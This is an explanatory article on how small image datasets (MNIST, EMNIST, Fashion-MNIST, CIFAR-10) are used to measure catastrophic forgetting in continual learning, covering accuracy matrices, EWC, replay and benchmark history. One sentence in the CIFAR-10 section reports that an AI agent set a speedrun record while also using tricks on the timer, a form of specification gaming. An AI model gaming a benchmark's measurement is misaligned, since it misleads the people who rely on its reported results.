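# Small image benchmarks for continual learning: what MNIST, EMNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 show about forgetting

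## The four datasets and how forgetting is measured on them

Continual learning, also called incremental learning, means training one model on a sequence of data whose content changes, without free access to the earlier data. The main difficulty is that neural networks tend to lose what they learned earlier. A network that learns to tell a handwritten 0 from a 1, and then trains only on 2s and 3s, may soon fail on the 0s and 1s. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and much of their work on it uses four sets of very small images: MNIST (handwritten digits), EMNIST (handwritten letters and digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10 (colour photographs).

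A neural network classifier takes an image as a list of numbers, one for each pixel (three if the image is in colour), and passes them through several layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. The last layer has one unit per class, and the class with the highest output is the prediction. To train the network, a program feeds it small batches of labelled images and computes a loss, a number that is large when the network gives the right label a low probability. The program then calculates how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, and adjusts every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

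Forgetting happens because the loss covers only the images in the current batch. When every batch holds only 2s and 3s, training changes the same weights that recognised the 0s and 1s, but the loss does not reflect any new errors on those older digits. Mixing all the digits together mostly fixes the problem, because a step that makes the network worse at recognising 0s raises the loss the next time a 0 appears.

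### The images

MNIST is the oldest and easiest of the four. It has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each a 28-by-28 greyscale image of a single digit from 0 to 9. LeCun, Cortes and Burges explain in *THE MNIST DATABASE* that they drew on two collections from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), one written by Census Bureau employees and the other, less neatly, by high-school students. NIST had meant the employees' digits for training and the students' for testing. LeCun and colleagues mixed the two collections in equal parts and made sure that no writer appeared in both the training and test sets. They also scaled every digit to fit a 20-by-20 box and centred it in the frame, so a network doesn't have to find the digit or allow for its size.

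MNIST digits are easy to classify. LeCun and colleagues list a test error of 12 per cent for a linear classifier, which has no hidden layer, and 0.23 per cent, or 23 mistakes in 10,000 digits, for a committee of 35 convolutional networks (networks whose units apply the same small filter at every position in the image). Cohen, Afshar and colleagues (2017) noted in *EMNIST* that several groups had published accuracies above 99.7 per cent, a level at which the labels themselves come into question.

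Cohen and colleagues built EMNIST by converting 814,255 handwritten digits and letters from a larger NIST collection into MNIST's format. Its several versions differ in their number of classes and in whether they merge the upper and lower case of a letter.

Fashion-MNIST is meant to be harder than MNIST, which has been criticised as too easy, but just as convenient to use. Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf (2017), in *Fashion-MNIST*, took front-view pictures of 70,000 products from the online shop Zalando, shrank them to 28 by 28 pixels, turned them grey and stored them in MNIST's file format, so researchers can switch datasets by changing only the download address. The ten classes are T-shirt/top, trouser, pullover, dress, coat, sandal, shirt, sneaker, bag and ankle boot, each with 6,000 training and 1,000 test images. At this size a shirt, a pullover and a coat can look much alike. When Xiao and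 colleagues ran the same classifiers on both datasets, a support vector machine (a standard method from before deep learning) scored 97.3 per cent on MNIST and 89.7 per cent on Fashion-MNIST. Deep networks do better on Fashion-MNIST but still score well below their MNIST results. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) cites 92.89 per cent for VGG16, a convolutional network with 16 layers.

CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, so each image is a list of 3,072 numbers, compared with 784 for an MNIST digit. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* lists the classes as airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck, with exactly 5,000 training and 1,000 test images in each. The classes do not overlap, and pickup trucks are excluded to keep them separate. Unlike MNIST digits, the objects are not centred in a standard box. Their pose, colour and background also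 vary, and a network has to learn to disregard these differences.

Li, Yamauchi and colleagues (2026), in *From the Drosophila Visual Connectome to General-Purpose Computer Vision*, measured the gap between MNIST and CIFAR-10 by training the same networks from scratch on each. A fully connected network, in which every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer, scored 97.5 per cent on MNIST and 52.6 per cent on CIFAR-10. ResNet18, a much larger convolutional network, scored 99.2 and 83.4 per cent. *Do Transformers Need Three Projections?* (2026) adds Fashion-MNIST to the comparison, using small versions of the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models.

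| | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Source of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | handwritten digits | clothing, shoes, bags | animals and vehicles | |
| Image | 28 × 28, grey | 28 × 28, grey | 32 × 32, colour | |
| Classes | 10 | 10 | 10 | |
| Training / test images | 60,000 / 10,000 | 60,000 / 10,000 | 50,000 / 10,000 | |
| Fully connected network | 97.5% | not tested | 52.6% | Li and colleagues |
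| Small transformer | about 98% | about 88% | 71.5% at best | *Do Transformers Need Three Projections?* |
| ResNet18 | 99.2% | not tested | 83.4% | Li and colleagues |

CIFAR-10 is hard only for networks that suit it badly or are trained poorly. In *CoSwin* (2025), a ResNet18 also trained from scratch scores the same 99.2 per cent on MNIST as in Li and colleagues' paper, but reaches 90.3 per cent on CIFAR-10, seven points higher. The architecture and images are the same, so the gain presumably comes from the training. The best model in *CoSwin* reaches 96.6 per cent. In *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (2024), Jordan gets the result in the title with a network of under two million weights, and trains another to 96 per cent in 46 seconds. He cites 94 per cent as human accuracy on the dataset. The best result in 2011 was 80.5 per cent. An AI agent, Anthropic's Claude Fable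 5, has since taken the speed record. Fulcrum's *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* reports that it cut the time to 94 per cent to 1.828 seconds by starting on shrunken images, a figure that excludes the tricks it also used on the timer.

These scores are the upper limit on accuracy in any experiment on forgetting. A fully connected network that learns CIFAR-10 in pieces and ends with 50 per cent accuracy on the ten classes has lost almost nothing, since it would have reached only about 53 per cent if trained on all the data at once. On MNIST, the same 50 per cent would mean it had lost about half the accuracy it could have reached.

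### Tasks, bounds and remedies

A task is one block of the training sequence, after which the data change. Researchers commonly make tasks by splitting a dataset by label. *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues, 2018) gives the standard example, MNIST split into five tasks, with the digits 0 and 1 first, then 2 and 3, and so on up to 8 and 9.

Two ways of training need no special method and serve as reference points. Plain sequential training takes each task in turn with no protection against forgetting, and it usually gives the lower bound. Joint training uses the pooled data of all the tasks, and it usually gives the upper bound. Shah, Arya and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Continual Learning via Drift-Plus-Penalty*, explain that a real system might not be able to train jointly because storage and computation grow with the number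 of tasks and data for future tasks is not yet available. Storage isn't much of a constraint on these small datasets, since MNIST's training images compress to under ten megabytes. Experimenters ban the use of old data to simulate situations where the restriction would be real.

Most methods that try to beat plain sequential training belong to one of two families. (A smaller family changes the network's structure, for instance by giving each task some units of its own.) Regularisation methods penalise changes to the weights that mattered for earlier tasks. Iordache, Burceanu and Dascalu (2026), in *Same Methods, Different Rankings*, write the general form, which in words is

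total loss = loss on the current task + λ × penalty for disturbing old knowledge

where λ is a number that the experimenter picks. In elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a widely used method of this family, the penalty is

½ × the sum over all weights j of F(j) × [w(j) − w_old(j)]²

Here w(j) is the current value of a weight, w_old(j) is its value at the end of the previous task, and F(j) is its importance. F(j) is the average squared gradient of the log-probability that the network assigns to the label, so it is high when a small change to the weight would change the predictions a lot. The penalty acts like a spring that pulls each weight toward its old value, with stiffer springs on more important weights. EWC stores no old images, but λ must be chosen well, because the network can't learn the new task if λ is too large and forgets the old one if λ is too small.

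Replay methods mix stored or generated examples of earlier tasks into later training. In the basic version that Shah and colleagues describe, each batch combines old examples from a fixed-size memory with examples from the current task. This restores, on a small scale, the mixing that makes joint training work. *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) introduces GEM, which uses the stored examples to check each update before making it. If the step would raise the loss on the stored examples of any earlier task, GEM takes the nearest step that would not.

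### The accuracy matrix

To measure forgetting, the experimenter tests the network after each task on held-out images from every task and records the accuracies in a grid. Let a(t, i), the entry in row t and column i, be the accuracy on task i just after the network finishes training on task t, and let T be the number of tasks. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato fill in the whole grid, including tasks the network has not yet seen, so they can also measure forward transfer, which is how much earlier training helps on a future task compared with a network whose weights are still random. Measuring forgetting requires only the cells on and below the diagonal.

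Three summary numbers come out of the grid.

Average accuracy = [a(T, 1) + a(T, 2) + … + a(T, T)] ÷ T

Backward transfer = the average, over tasks i = 1 to T − 1, of a(T, i) − a(i, i)

Measured forgetting = the average, over tasks i = 1 to T − 1, of [the highest a(t, i) for any t from i to T − 1] − a(T, i)

Average accuracy is the mean of the bottom row. Backward transfer is the average of the bottom row minus the diagonal, that is, the accuracy on each task at the end minus the accuracy right after learning it. It is negative when the network has forgotten. Measured forgetting, which Chaudhry and colleagues defined, has the opposite sign and replaces the diagonal with the best accuracy the network had on each task before it trained on the final one. Both measures leave out the last task because no training follows it.

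Take an invented case with three tasks:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After task 1 | 0.99 | | |
| After task 2 | 0.85 | 0.97 | |
| After task 3 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.98 |

The average accuracy is (0.60 + 0.80 + 0.98) ÷ 3 = 0.793. Accuracy fell by 0.99 − 0.60 = 0.39 on the first task and by 0.97 − 0.80 = 0.17 on the second, so forgetting is (0.39 + 0.17) ÷ 2 = 0.28. Backward transfer is −0.28. The middle value, 0.85, is not used in any of these figures, and would be only if it were above 0.99.

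Forgetting and backward transfer differ in size when accuracy on a task rises before it falls. Chaudhry and colleagues give a four-task example in which accuracy on the first task runs 0.7, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5. Forgetting for that task is 0.3, measured from the peak, and backward transfer is −0.2, measured from the starting accuracy. They prefer the peak because it includes what the network gained on task 1 while training on task 2. Their forgetting measure is negative when training on the last task raises accuracy on an earlier task above its previous best.

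A low forgetting score doesn't show that a network is good, because a network that learned almost nothing has little to forget. Suppose another network scores 0.55 and 0.56 on the first two tasks just after learning them, and finishes with 0.54, 0.55 and 0.57 on the three tasks. Its measured forgetting is 0.01, compared with 0.28 for the network in the table, but its average accuracy is only 0.553.

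Lopez-Paz and Ranzato made 20 tasks out of MNIST by rotating the digits through a different angle for each task, with 1,000 training images per task. As one comparison, they trained a separate network for every task. Separate networks cannot overwrite each other, so backward transfer was zero. But to keep the total size comparable, each network had only a twentieth of the hidden units, five per layer. After one pass through the data, the separate networks' average accuracy was 0.56, compared with 0.86 for GEM.

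The two numbers together also tell one how well the network knew each task when it had just learned it, since

average accuracy just after learning = average accuracy − [(T − 1) ÷ T] × backward transfer

For the three-task table this gives 0.793 + ⅔ × 0.28 = 0.98, which matches the mean of 0.99, 0.97 and 0.98. The formula also helps explain why more training lowered the final accuracy in the rotated-digit experiment. Plain sequential training ended at 0.53 with a backward transfer of −0.08 after one pass over each task, and at 0.43 with a backward transfer of −0.40 after five. By the formula, the network's accuracy just after learning a task averaged about 0.61 with one pass and about 0.81 with five. The extra passes taught the network more, but it then forgot far more of what it had learned.

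That experiment also shows that joint training, though customarily treated as an upper bound, can be beaten. With one pass over the data, it reached 0.83, three points below GEM, plausibly because GEM reuses its stored images repeatedly while joint training saw each image once.

Chaudhry and colleagues call the failure to learn intransigence, and measure it as the accuracy that a jointly trained network reaches on task t, minus a(t, t). In practice, methods that reduce forgetting tend to increase intransigence. *Class-Incremental Learning* (2023), a survey of methods, reports that plain sequential training does best on intransigence and that methods with more regularisation do worse, as one would expect from the picture of the springs. Reporting only forgetting therefore makes methods that barely change the weights look better than they are.

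*Incremental Learning with Maximum Entropy Regularization* (2019) raises a different objection, that the forgetting measure also counts falls in accuracy that may only reflect confusion between similar classes. For example, a network that has learned the digits 0 to 3 and then learns 8 may start labelling some 3s as 8s. It may still recognise a 3 as well as before, but now has one more plausible answer to choose from. The paper proposes following individual test images across the change of task to see how the confusion over each one shifts. The objection is sound, but it applies most strongly when the list of possible answers grows during training.

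The length of that list also sets the chance level, the accuracy of blind guessing, which is 50 per cent for two equally common classes and 10 per cent for ten. Chaudhry and colleagues' five MNIST tasks allow either, depending on whether the network is given each image's task at test time. If it is, the network chooses between 8 and 9 for an image from the last task, and if not, it chooses among all ten digits. When the network has to choose among every class so far, chance falls from 50 per cent after the first pair of digits to 10 per cent after the fifth. A final accuracy of 0.60 on the first task, as in the worked example, can therefore be poor or fair. If each task is a choice between two classes, the network went from 0.49 above chance to 0.10 above it, losing about four fifths of its margin. If each task contains all ten digits, as the rotated ones do, the same drop of 0.39 took it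 from 0.89 above chance to 0.50 above it, a loss of less than half.

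## How these datasets became the default tests

None of the four datasets was built to study forgetting, and research on forgetting in neural networks is older than all of them. That research began in psychology, where small neural networks served as models of human memory. In *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, French (1999) reviews the first decade of this work and credits McCloskey and Cohen (1989) and Ratcliff (1990) with revealing the problem.

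McCloskey and Cohen taught a network the 17 single-digit sums that contain a 1, from 1 + 1 to 9 + 1, until it got all of them right. Then they trained it on the 17 sums that contain a 2. Within five rounds, its score on the old sums fell from 100 to 20 per cent. After five more rounds it was 1 per cent, and by the fifteenth the network got none of them right. In an older experiment by Barnes and Underwood, volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives ("dax" with "regal", for example) and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. They forgot the old pairs gradually, much more slowly than the networks did, and the networks' forgetting is called catastrophic because of this contrast.

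Some early researchers also measured how long a network took to relearn old material. Hetherington and Seidenberg found that networks which seemed to have lost everything could often recover it very quickly, though later work found that not all forgetting is so easily reversed. Relearning time has since dropped out of the usual scores (average accuracy, backward transfer and measured forgetting), so a network that needs only brief retraining can get the same score as one that has to start again.

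### Split digits and scrambled digits

Goodfellow, Mirza and colleagues (2013) write in *An Empirical Investigation of Catastrophic Forgetting in Gradient-Based Neural Networks* that catastrophic forgetting attracted little attention after deep learning took off in 2006. They credit Srivastava, Masci and colleagues (2013) with reviving the subject in *Compete to Compute*.

Srivastava and colleagues were mainly interested in a new kind of network, and forgetting was a side question. The network's units come in pairs, and only the more active unit of each pair passes on its output. They expected different inputs to use different units, so that learning something new would leave much of the old knowledge intact. To check this, they divided MNIST into the digits 0 to 4 and 5 to 9. They trained a network on the first half, stored the weights of its output layer, and trained it on the second half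 with a fresh output layer. They then put the stored output layer back and tested the network on the first half again. The table gives the average error over ten random starting points.

| Type of unit | Error on 0–4 after learning 0–4 | Error on 0–4 after also learning 5–9 |
|---|---|---|
| Winner-take-all pairs | 1.6% | 6.1% |
| Rectified linear (negative values become zero) | 1.3% | 16.6% |
| Sigmoid (output squashed between 0 and 1) | 1.4% | 57.8% |

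Guessing among five digits gives an error of 80 per cent, so even the sigmoid network had kept something.

Goodfellow and colleagues objected that this was a single pair of tasks, with one set of training settings for every network. They ran three pairs, which differed in how the second task related to the first. In one pair, the network judged whether Amazon reviews were positive or negative, first for one product category and then for another. Another pair combined Amazon reviews with MNIST digits. The third pair was meant to have the same content in different formats. They compared this to a Spanish speaker learning Italian, who already has the concept of the second person of "to be" and only has to attach the Italian word "sei" to it, preferably without losing the Spanish "eres".

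To imitate this, they used MNIST twice and shuffled the pixels differently each time. The shuffle is the same for every image in a task, so the digits look like noise to a person but remain learnable for a network that treats an image as a list of numbers. In principle, the network could keep what it learned about pen strokes and how they combine into digits, and learn only which pixels now make up each stroke.

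The networks largely managed both tasks, but apparently not by attaching new pixels to old strokes, which would have meant changing the first-layer weights that connect to the pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues plotted those weights for their best network and saw no noticeable change after the switch to the new task, so they inferred that the higher layers had adapted instead. The evidence is thin because it comes from inspecting one network's weights, and they worded their conclusion cautiously.

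Their other finding, that the ranking of unit types depends on the pair of tasks, has held up better. They tried eight combinations of unit type and training method on each pair, with 25 random settings for each combination. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, helped every time. Winner-take-all units had done best in the split-digit test, the first MNIST test of forgetting, no more than a year earlier. But on the scrambled digits, when trained without dropout, they did worse than every other type except sigmoid units over most of the range.

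### From a question to a standard test

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, used the scrambled digits to test EWC rather than to study concepts. They needed a series of tasks that were equally hard but required different solutions, and shuffling the pixels of one dataset produces as many of these as needed. Earlier work had handled at most two shuffles. On the longer sequences that Kirkpatrick and colleagues used, dropout was no longer enough, while the error with EWC grew only modestly. Researchers now call this test Permuted MNIST.

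Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017), in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*, reused the test a few months later for a method related to EWC that estimates each weight's importance during training. They compared the two methods by copying EWC's curve from the plot in Kirkpatrick and colleagues' paper instead of running EWC themselves, which they could do only because both papers used the same test.

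Zenke and colleagues also added their own tests. One was Split MNIST, a sequence of five digit pairs. Each pair has its own output units, to avoid interference between digits in the output layer when the labels change. By the end of the sequence, the network without their method was back at chance, 50 per cent, on the first two pairs, while the network with it had lost little accuracy. For a harder test, they trained a convolutional network on all of CIFAR-10 and then on five groups of ten classes from CIFAR-100, a related dataset with 100 classes. An appendix describes a smaller experiment that splits CIFAR-10 itself into two tasks of five classes each.

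That appendix describes an early form of Split CIFAR-10, a name researchers now also use for other tests. *Hierarchically Structured Task-Agnostic Continual Learning* (2022) divides the ten classes into five tasks of two, by analogy with the digit pairs. *Benchmarking Continual Learning from Cognitive Perspectives* (2023), a comparison of seven methods, lists one, two or five tasks under the same name. Split CIFAR-10 scores from two papers may therefore come from different experiments.

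The credit for these tests has also become muddled. Kirkpatrick and colleagues cite both 2013 papers for the scrambled pixels, but Srivastava and colleagues divided the digits and left the pixels in place. The mix-up may come from another experiment in the Srivastava paper, headed "Permutation Invariant MNIST", where the phrase only means that the network doesn't use the pixels' positions. Later papers usually credit the division by class to Zenke and colleagues, although Srivastava and colleagues had split MNIST in two four years earlier.

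### Why the tests spread

The most obvious reason is that experiments on these datasets need little computing. The network that Zenke and colleagues used for Split MNIST has about 270,000 weights, and training it on all five tasks takes roughly 9,400 updates, which an ordinary computer can do in minutes. Kirkpatrick and colleagues also tested EWC on a network that learned ten Atari games in turn, but applied the penalty to a game only after the network had played at least 20 million frames of it. Far more researchers could repeat an experiment with digits than the one with games. Short runs also make it practical to test many configurations, such as the 600 random ones that Goodfellow and colleagues tried across their three pairs of tasks.

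The files are also small. According to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a state-of-the-art workstation at AT&T Bell Laboratories in 1995 had 64 megabytes of memory. MNIST's training images take up 47 megabytes uncompressed, so they would just fit. Code for working with the datasets already exists too. Xiao and colleagues attribute MNIST's popularity partly to the helper functions and examples that come with every machine learning library, and Zenke and colleagues took their CIFAR network from the standard example in one such library, Keras.

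These task sequences suit research on forgetting because they are easy to reproduce and have a known accuracy ceiling. A program can regenerate a scrambled task's list of 784 pixel positions from a single number, and dividing the digits into consecutive pairs involves no randomness. A fully connected network that scores 98 per cent on MNIST should also reach about 98 per cent on any scrambled version when trained on that version alone, so an experimenter can attribute most of any shortfall to the sequence. Real-world data that change over time rarely allow this, because the later data may be harder.

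Once several papers had used a test, researchers had a reason to use it in the next one. *Improving Performance in Continual Learning Tasks using Bio-Inspired Architectures* (2023) describes Split MNIST and Split CIFAR-10 as "extensively adopted in the literature" and cites three papers from 2017. In *Towards Robust Evaluations of Continual Learning* (2018), Farquhar and Gal say that authors "feel compelled by the reviewing process" to repeat the tests of older papers. They offer no survey of authors or reviews to support this, but it fits the pattern of citations. They name nine papers from 2017 to 2019 that use Permuted MNIST, which they say researchers have repurposed from a study of something else.

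A shared test is useful even if reviewers impose it, because methods tested on different data are hard to compare. Farquhar and Gal argue that the usual designs leave out some of the five conditions they consider essential for real applications, which makes regularisation methods such as EWC look better than they are. They accept the digits themselves and recommend a stricter form of Split MNIST as a simple baseline. They warn that switching to harder images before fixing the design would do little to measure progress.

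### Drop-in replacements

Researchers who found MNIST too easy had good reason to keep its format, since so much code and practice already relied on it. Cohen and colleagues explain that the large NIST collection behind EMNIST had been public since 1995, but in a compressed, proprietary file format whose unpacking software is difficult to compile on modern systems. The few groups that used it each chose their own classes, training and test split, and image preparation, which made their results hard to compare. EMNIST standardized these choices. One of its six versions matches MNIST in classes and size, mainly to check the conversion against the original.

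Xiao and colleagues found EMNIST still too inconvenient because its extra classes require users to extend the loading code and change the network's output layer. They therefore kept Fashion-MNIST to ten classes. To make the clothes resemble the digits, they centred each product and inverted the brightness, which turns the light background dark. They left out white products because these hardly stood out from the background.

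Any program that scrambles or splits MNIST can do the same to Fashion-MNIST unchanged. *Continual Learning* (2020), a thesis on replay methods, cites this compatibility and greater difficulty as reasons for choosing Fashion-MNIST and KMNIST, a similar set of handwritten Japanese characters. *Toward Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning* (Nguyen, Achille and colleagues, 2019) mentions Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR among the datasets that suit such tests, but not EMNIST, perhaps because EMNIST has more classes.

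Fashion-MNIST is a drop-in replacement for MNIST that changes only the images, so any flaw in how a test defines its tasks remains. Farquhar and Gal ran the same comparisons on both datasets and found that Fashion-MNIST was harder but the methods ranked in the same order.

### Present use

Nobody seems to have published a count of how often each benchmark appears in continual learning papers. Nguyen and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the most common ones used MNIST, but they gave no figures. The eight datasets in *Benchmarking Continual Learning from Cognitive Perspectives* include Split MNIST, Permuted MNIST, Split CIFAR-10 and Rotated MNIST, the test with rotated digits from Lopez-Paz and Ranzato.

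Recent papers still use these tests. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) replicate the original EWC paper under the same title, *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, using Permuted MNIST and adding Rotated MNIST. They confirm that a network trained with EWC forgets much less than one given plain sequential training, though it learns new tasks slightly less well. Garg, Kolhe and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning*, propose a new training method and evaluate it on Permuted, Split and Rotated MNIST, Split CIFAR-10 and Split CIFAR-100, which they call "standard continual learning benchmarks".

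*Dive into Deep Learning* describes MNIST as now more of a sanity check than a benchmark, and some researchers who study forgetting treat it that way. Shah and colleagues, also writing in 2026, use Split MNIST to check whether a real network behaves as their theory predicts. They compare their method with its rivals on Split CIFAR-10, Split CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a set of somewhat larger photographs. Garg and colleagues, by contrast, still use the three MNIST tests as part of the evidence for their method.

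Critics of current practice also refer to these tests. In *Implicit Assumptions About Tasks in Continual Learning*, Korte, Bedhotiya and colleagues (2026) argue that how an experimenter divides data into tasks affects how much forgetting the experiment finds. Their experiments use artificial data, but they use two MNIST digits as an example of a task, and they trace the two main ways of making tasks from images back to Goodfellow and colleagues and Zenke and colleagues.

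## Permuted MNIST and other tests that scramble the pixels

Each task in Permuted MNIST applies its own random ordering of the 784 pixels to every image and leaves the labels unchanged, so a scrambled 7 is still labeled 7. The network uses the same ten output units for every task and receives no information about which ordering produced an image. Such a test is called domain-incremental because the set of labels stays the same while the images change.

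Every task is equally hard for a fully connected network, because its structure doesn't depend on which pixels are neighbours. The first layer multiplies the list of pixels x by a grid of weights W. Scrambling replaces x with Px, where P is the reordering. If the columns of W are reordered to match, giving WPᵀ, the layer's result is WPᵀPx, which equals Wx. Reordering the first layer's weights therefore turns a solution to one task into an equally accurate solution to any other, with no change to the higher layers. The difficulty is finding one set of weights that works for all the orderings at once. Convolutional networks lose their usual advantage here, since scrambling breaks up the small patches that their filters cover.

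Rotated MNIST changes the images less drastically than Permuted MNIST does. Researchers often use the two tests together. *ONG* (2025), for example, evaluates a new training method on both.

### The EWC penalty over many tasks

On a sequence of tasks, EWC adds a separate penalty for each earlier task, so it trains the network on

loss on the current task + (λ ÷ 2) × the sum, over all earlier tasks t and all weights j, of F_t(j) × [w(j) − w_t(j)]²

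Here w_t(j) and F_t(j) are the value and importance of weight j at the end of task t. If two weights have importances of 4 and 0.01 and each moves by 0.5, then with λ set to 1 the first move adds 0.5 to the loss and the second adds 0.00125. Training will therefore mostly use the second weight to learn the new task. The terms for different tasks add up to a single quadratic in each weight, so the program needs to keep only two running totals per weight, however many tasks there are.

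The penalty approximates the loss on the old tasks. Training on a task ends near a low point of its loss, where the slope is close to zero, so a small move away from that point raises the loss by roughly half the curvature times the square of the distance. F estimates the curvature for each weight separately, so the penalty ignores how changes to several weights combine. The approximation also holds only near the old solution. Farquhar and Gal point out that after many tasks the weights may be far from where EWC estimated their importance, which is one reason success on two tasks is weak evidence of success on twenty.

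In *Linear Mode Connectivity in Multitask and Continual Learning* (2020), Mirzadeh, Farajtabar and colleagues ran 20 tasks each of Permuted MNIST and Rotated MNIST on a network with two hidden layers of 256 units. They knew the criticisms of Permuted MNIST but kept it for consistency with earlier papers. The rotations were random angles between 0 and 180 degrees. The replay method in the table stored one image per class per task.

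| Training | Permuted: average accuracy | Permuted: forgetting | Rotated: average accuracy | Rotated: forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential | 44.4% | 0.53 | 46.3% | 0.52 |
| EWC | 70.7% | 0.23 | 48.5% | 0.48 |
| Replay | 72.4% | 0.16 | 69.2% | 0.21 |
| Joint | 89.5% | 0 | 89.8% | 0 |

Plain sequential training forgets about equally on Permuted MNIST and Rotated MNIST, and joint training reaches the same accuracy on both. EWC closes 58 per cent of the gap between sequential and joint training on Permuted MNIST but only 5 per cent on Rotated MNIST, where its gain of 2.2 points is not much larger than the variation between runs. Replay closes more than half the gap on each. The tests therefore seem to differ much more in how well EWC's penalty works than in how badly an unprotected network forgets.

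### Why scrambled images suit the penalty

Farquhar and Gal trace EWC's success on scrambled pixels to how confident the network is when a new task begins. The slope of the loss with respect to output k is p(k) − y(k), where p(k) is the probability that the network gives to class k, and y(k) is 1 for the right label and 0 for the others. If the network is completely unsure about a scrambled 7, it gives each class a probability of 0.1. The slope is then −0.9 for output 7 and 0.1 for each of the other nine, so training raises the output for 7 and lowers the others. In a batch where all ten digits are equally common, these slopes roughly cancel out at each output.

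In Split MNIST with one shared head, a network trained on the digits 0 to 4 may give a 7 from the next task a probability close to 1 of being a 2. Training then lowers the output for 2 and raises the output for 7, and the gradient on each has a magnitude close to 1, so the early steps are large. The new task has no images of the old digits to raise their outputs again, so those outputs all fall together.

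The penalty can do little about those first steps. At the start of a task, the weights are where the previous task left them, so the term protecting that task is zero and so is its slope. The penalty pulls harder only as the weights move away. If the early steps are large, the weights may leave the region where the penalty is a good approximation before it has much effect. When the early steps are small, as on Permuted MNIST, the penalty influences the weights throughout training.

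To check the first part of this argument, Farquhar and Gal measured the entropy of the network's predictions early in the second task. Entropy, −Σ p(k) ln p(k), is 0 if the network is certain and 2.30 if it spreads its probability evenly over ten classes. The average was 0.453 on Permuted MNIST, the entropy of a split of roughly 83 to 17 between two classes. On Split MNIST it was 0.003, the entropy of a prediction that gives one class a probability of about 0.9997. The network was far less certain on scrambled digits, though still well short of guessing evenly.

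They then compared the gradients in the last layer during the first 15 mini-batches of the second task, averaging over 100 runs. The part due to the new images was much larger on Split MNIST, both in absolute terms and relative to the penalty. Farquhar's doctoral thesis, *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022), repeats the entropy figures and calls Permuted MNIST "an unrealistic best case scenario" for continual learning. He argues that new situations in the world tend to look confusingly like old ones. In the earlier paper, he and Gal compared the scrambling to randomly rewiring every sensor on a Mars rover.

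The measurement supports the explanation but doesn't prove it. Farquhar and Gal made it on a network trained with a relative of EWC that keeps a probability distribution for each weight. The comparison also changes the labels as well as the images. The images in the second Split MNIST task look like old ones, but the network has so far learned never to give their labels, so some of the overconfidence must come from the labels. When Farquhar and Gal multiplied the penalty by 10, 100 and 1,000 on Split MNIST, performance did not improve significantly. They concluded that the penalty is not only too weak at the start but also pushes the weights in the wrong direction.

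Rotated MNIST helps separate the two causes, because every task uses the same ten labels. Mirzadeh and colleagues' results suggest that resemblance alone can make EWC fail. A 6 rotated 180 degrees looks like a 9, and the network will confidently misclassify it. Another, simpler cause may be that rotated digits stay in the middle of the frame, so every task relies on the same input pixels. Scrambling spreads the ink over the whole frame, including positions near the edge that are black in almost every unscrambled digit. If black is stored as zero, the weights attached to those positions have near-zero importance after training on ordinary digits, so EWC leaves them free for the next task.

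### A replication

Loke and colleagues repeated the EWC experiments using two hidden layers of 400 units. They compared EWC with plain sequential training and with a penalty that treats every weight as equally important. EWC again forgot least on three scrambled tasks, but they could not reach the accuracy reported in the original paper. They suggested that differences in tuning, architecture and computing power might explain the gap, and that the original authors might not have disclosed some training choices.

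On ten scrambled tasks, with ten passes over the data for each, EWC was clearly better than plain training only on the first task. Accuracy over all the tasks was about the same for both, and plain training had forgotten little. On ten rotations, in steps of 10 degrees from 0 to 90, EWC did better both on the first task and overall. This is the reverse of what Mirzadeh and colleagues found. The angles may explain part of the disagreement. A digit turned by another 10 degrees looks much like the last version and has the same label, so the network's confident predictions are mostly right, whereas random angles up to 180 degrees can produce large jumps. EWC also has less room to help on scrambled digits if plain training already forgets little on them.

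The replication was also sensitive to λ, the strength of the penalty. A λ of 1,000 did best in cross-validation (trying out settings on held-out data), but the final three-task experiments used 10,000 or 20,000, and very high values sometimes made training diverge.

Loke and colleagues also tried the original paper's rule for early stopping, which ends training on a task when the error on a validation set keeps rising. In their version, the validation set included test images from all earlier tasks. Forgetting the old tasks triggered the stop, so most tasks got only about two effective passes over the data. A rule like this itself protects against forgetting, and it relies on old data that continual learning is supposed to do without.

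### Scrambling part of the image

Loke and colleagues also found that rotations of 0, 40 and 90 degrees caused more forgetting than three full scrambles, while rotations of 0, 10 and 20 degrees caused about as little as the scrambles. In *The Importance of Being Lazy*, Graldi, Breccia and colleagues (2025) varied how much tasks differ by scrambling only some of the pixels. They define task similarity as the share of pixels that stay in place, so it is 1 for repeated copies of plain MNIST and 0 for Permuted MNIST. The scrambled pixels form a square in the middle of the image that grows as similarity falls.

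The similarity scale puts tasks in order, but its values are easy to misread. At a similarity of 0.5, half of the 784 pixels are scrambled, in a square about 20 pixels wide. Every MNIST digit fits in a box of that size, so most of the ink is scrambled and the pixels left in place are mostly blank border.

Graldi and colleagues studied whether wider networks, those with more units per layer, forget less. Earlier studies had disagreed about this. In a very wide network, each unit contributes little to the output. Under the usual scaling of the weights and learning rate, the network can then fit a new task while its hidden units barely change what they respond to. Graldi and colleagues call this lazy training. They call it rich training when a different scaling makes the hidden units change by a similar amount at any width. One number, from near 0 (lazy) to 1 (rich), sets where a network falls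 between the two.

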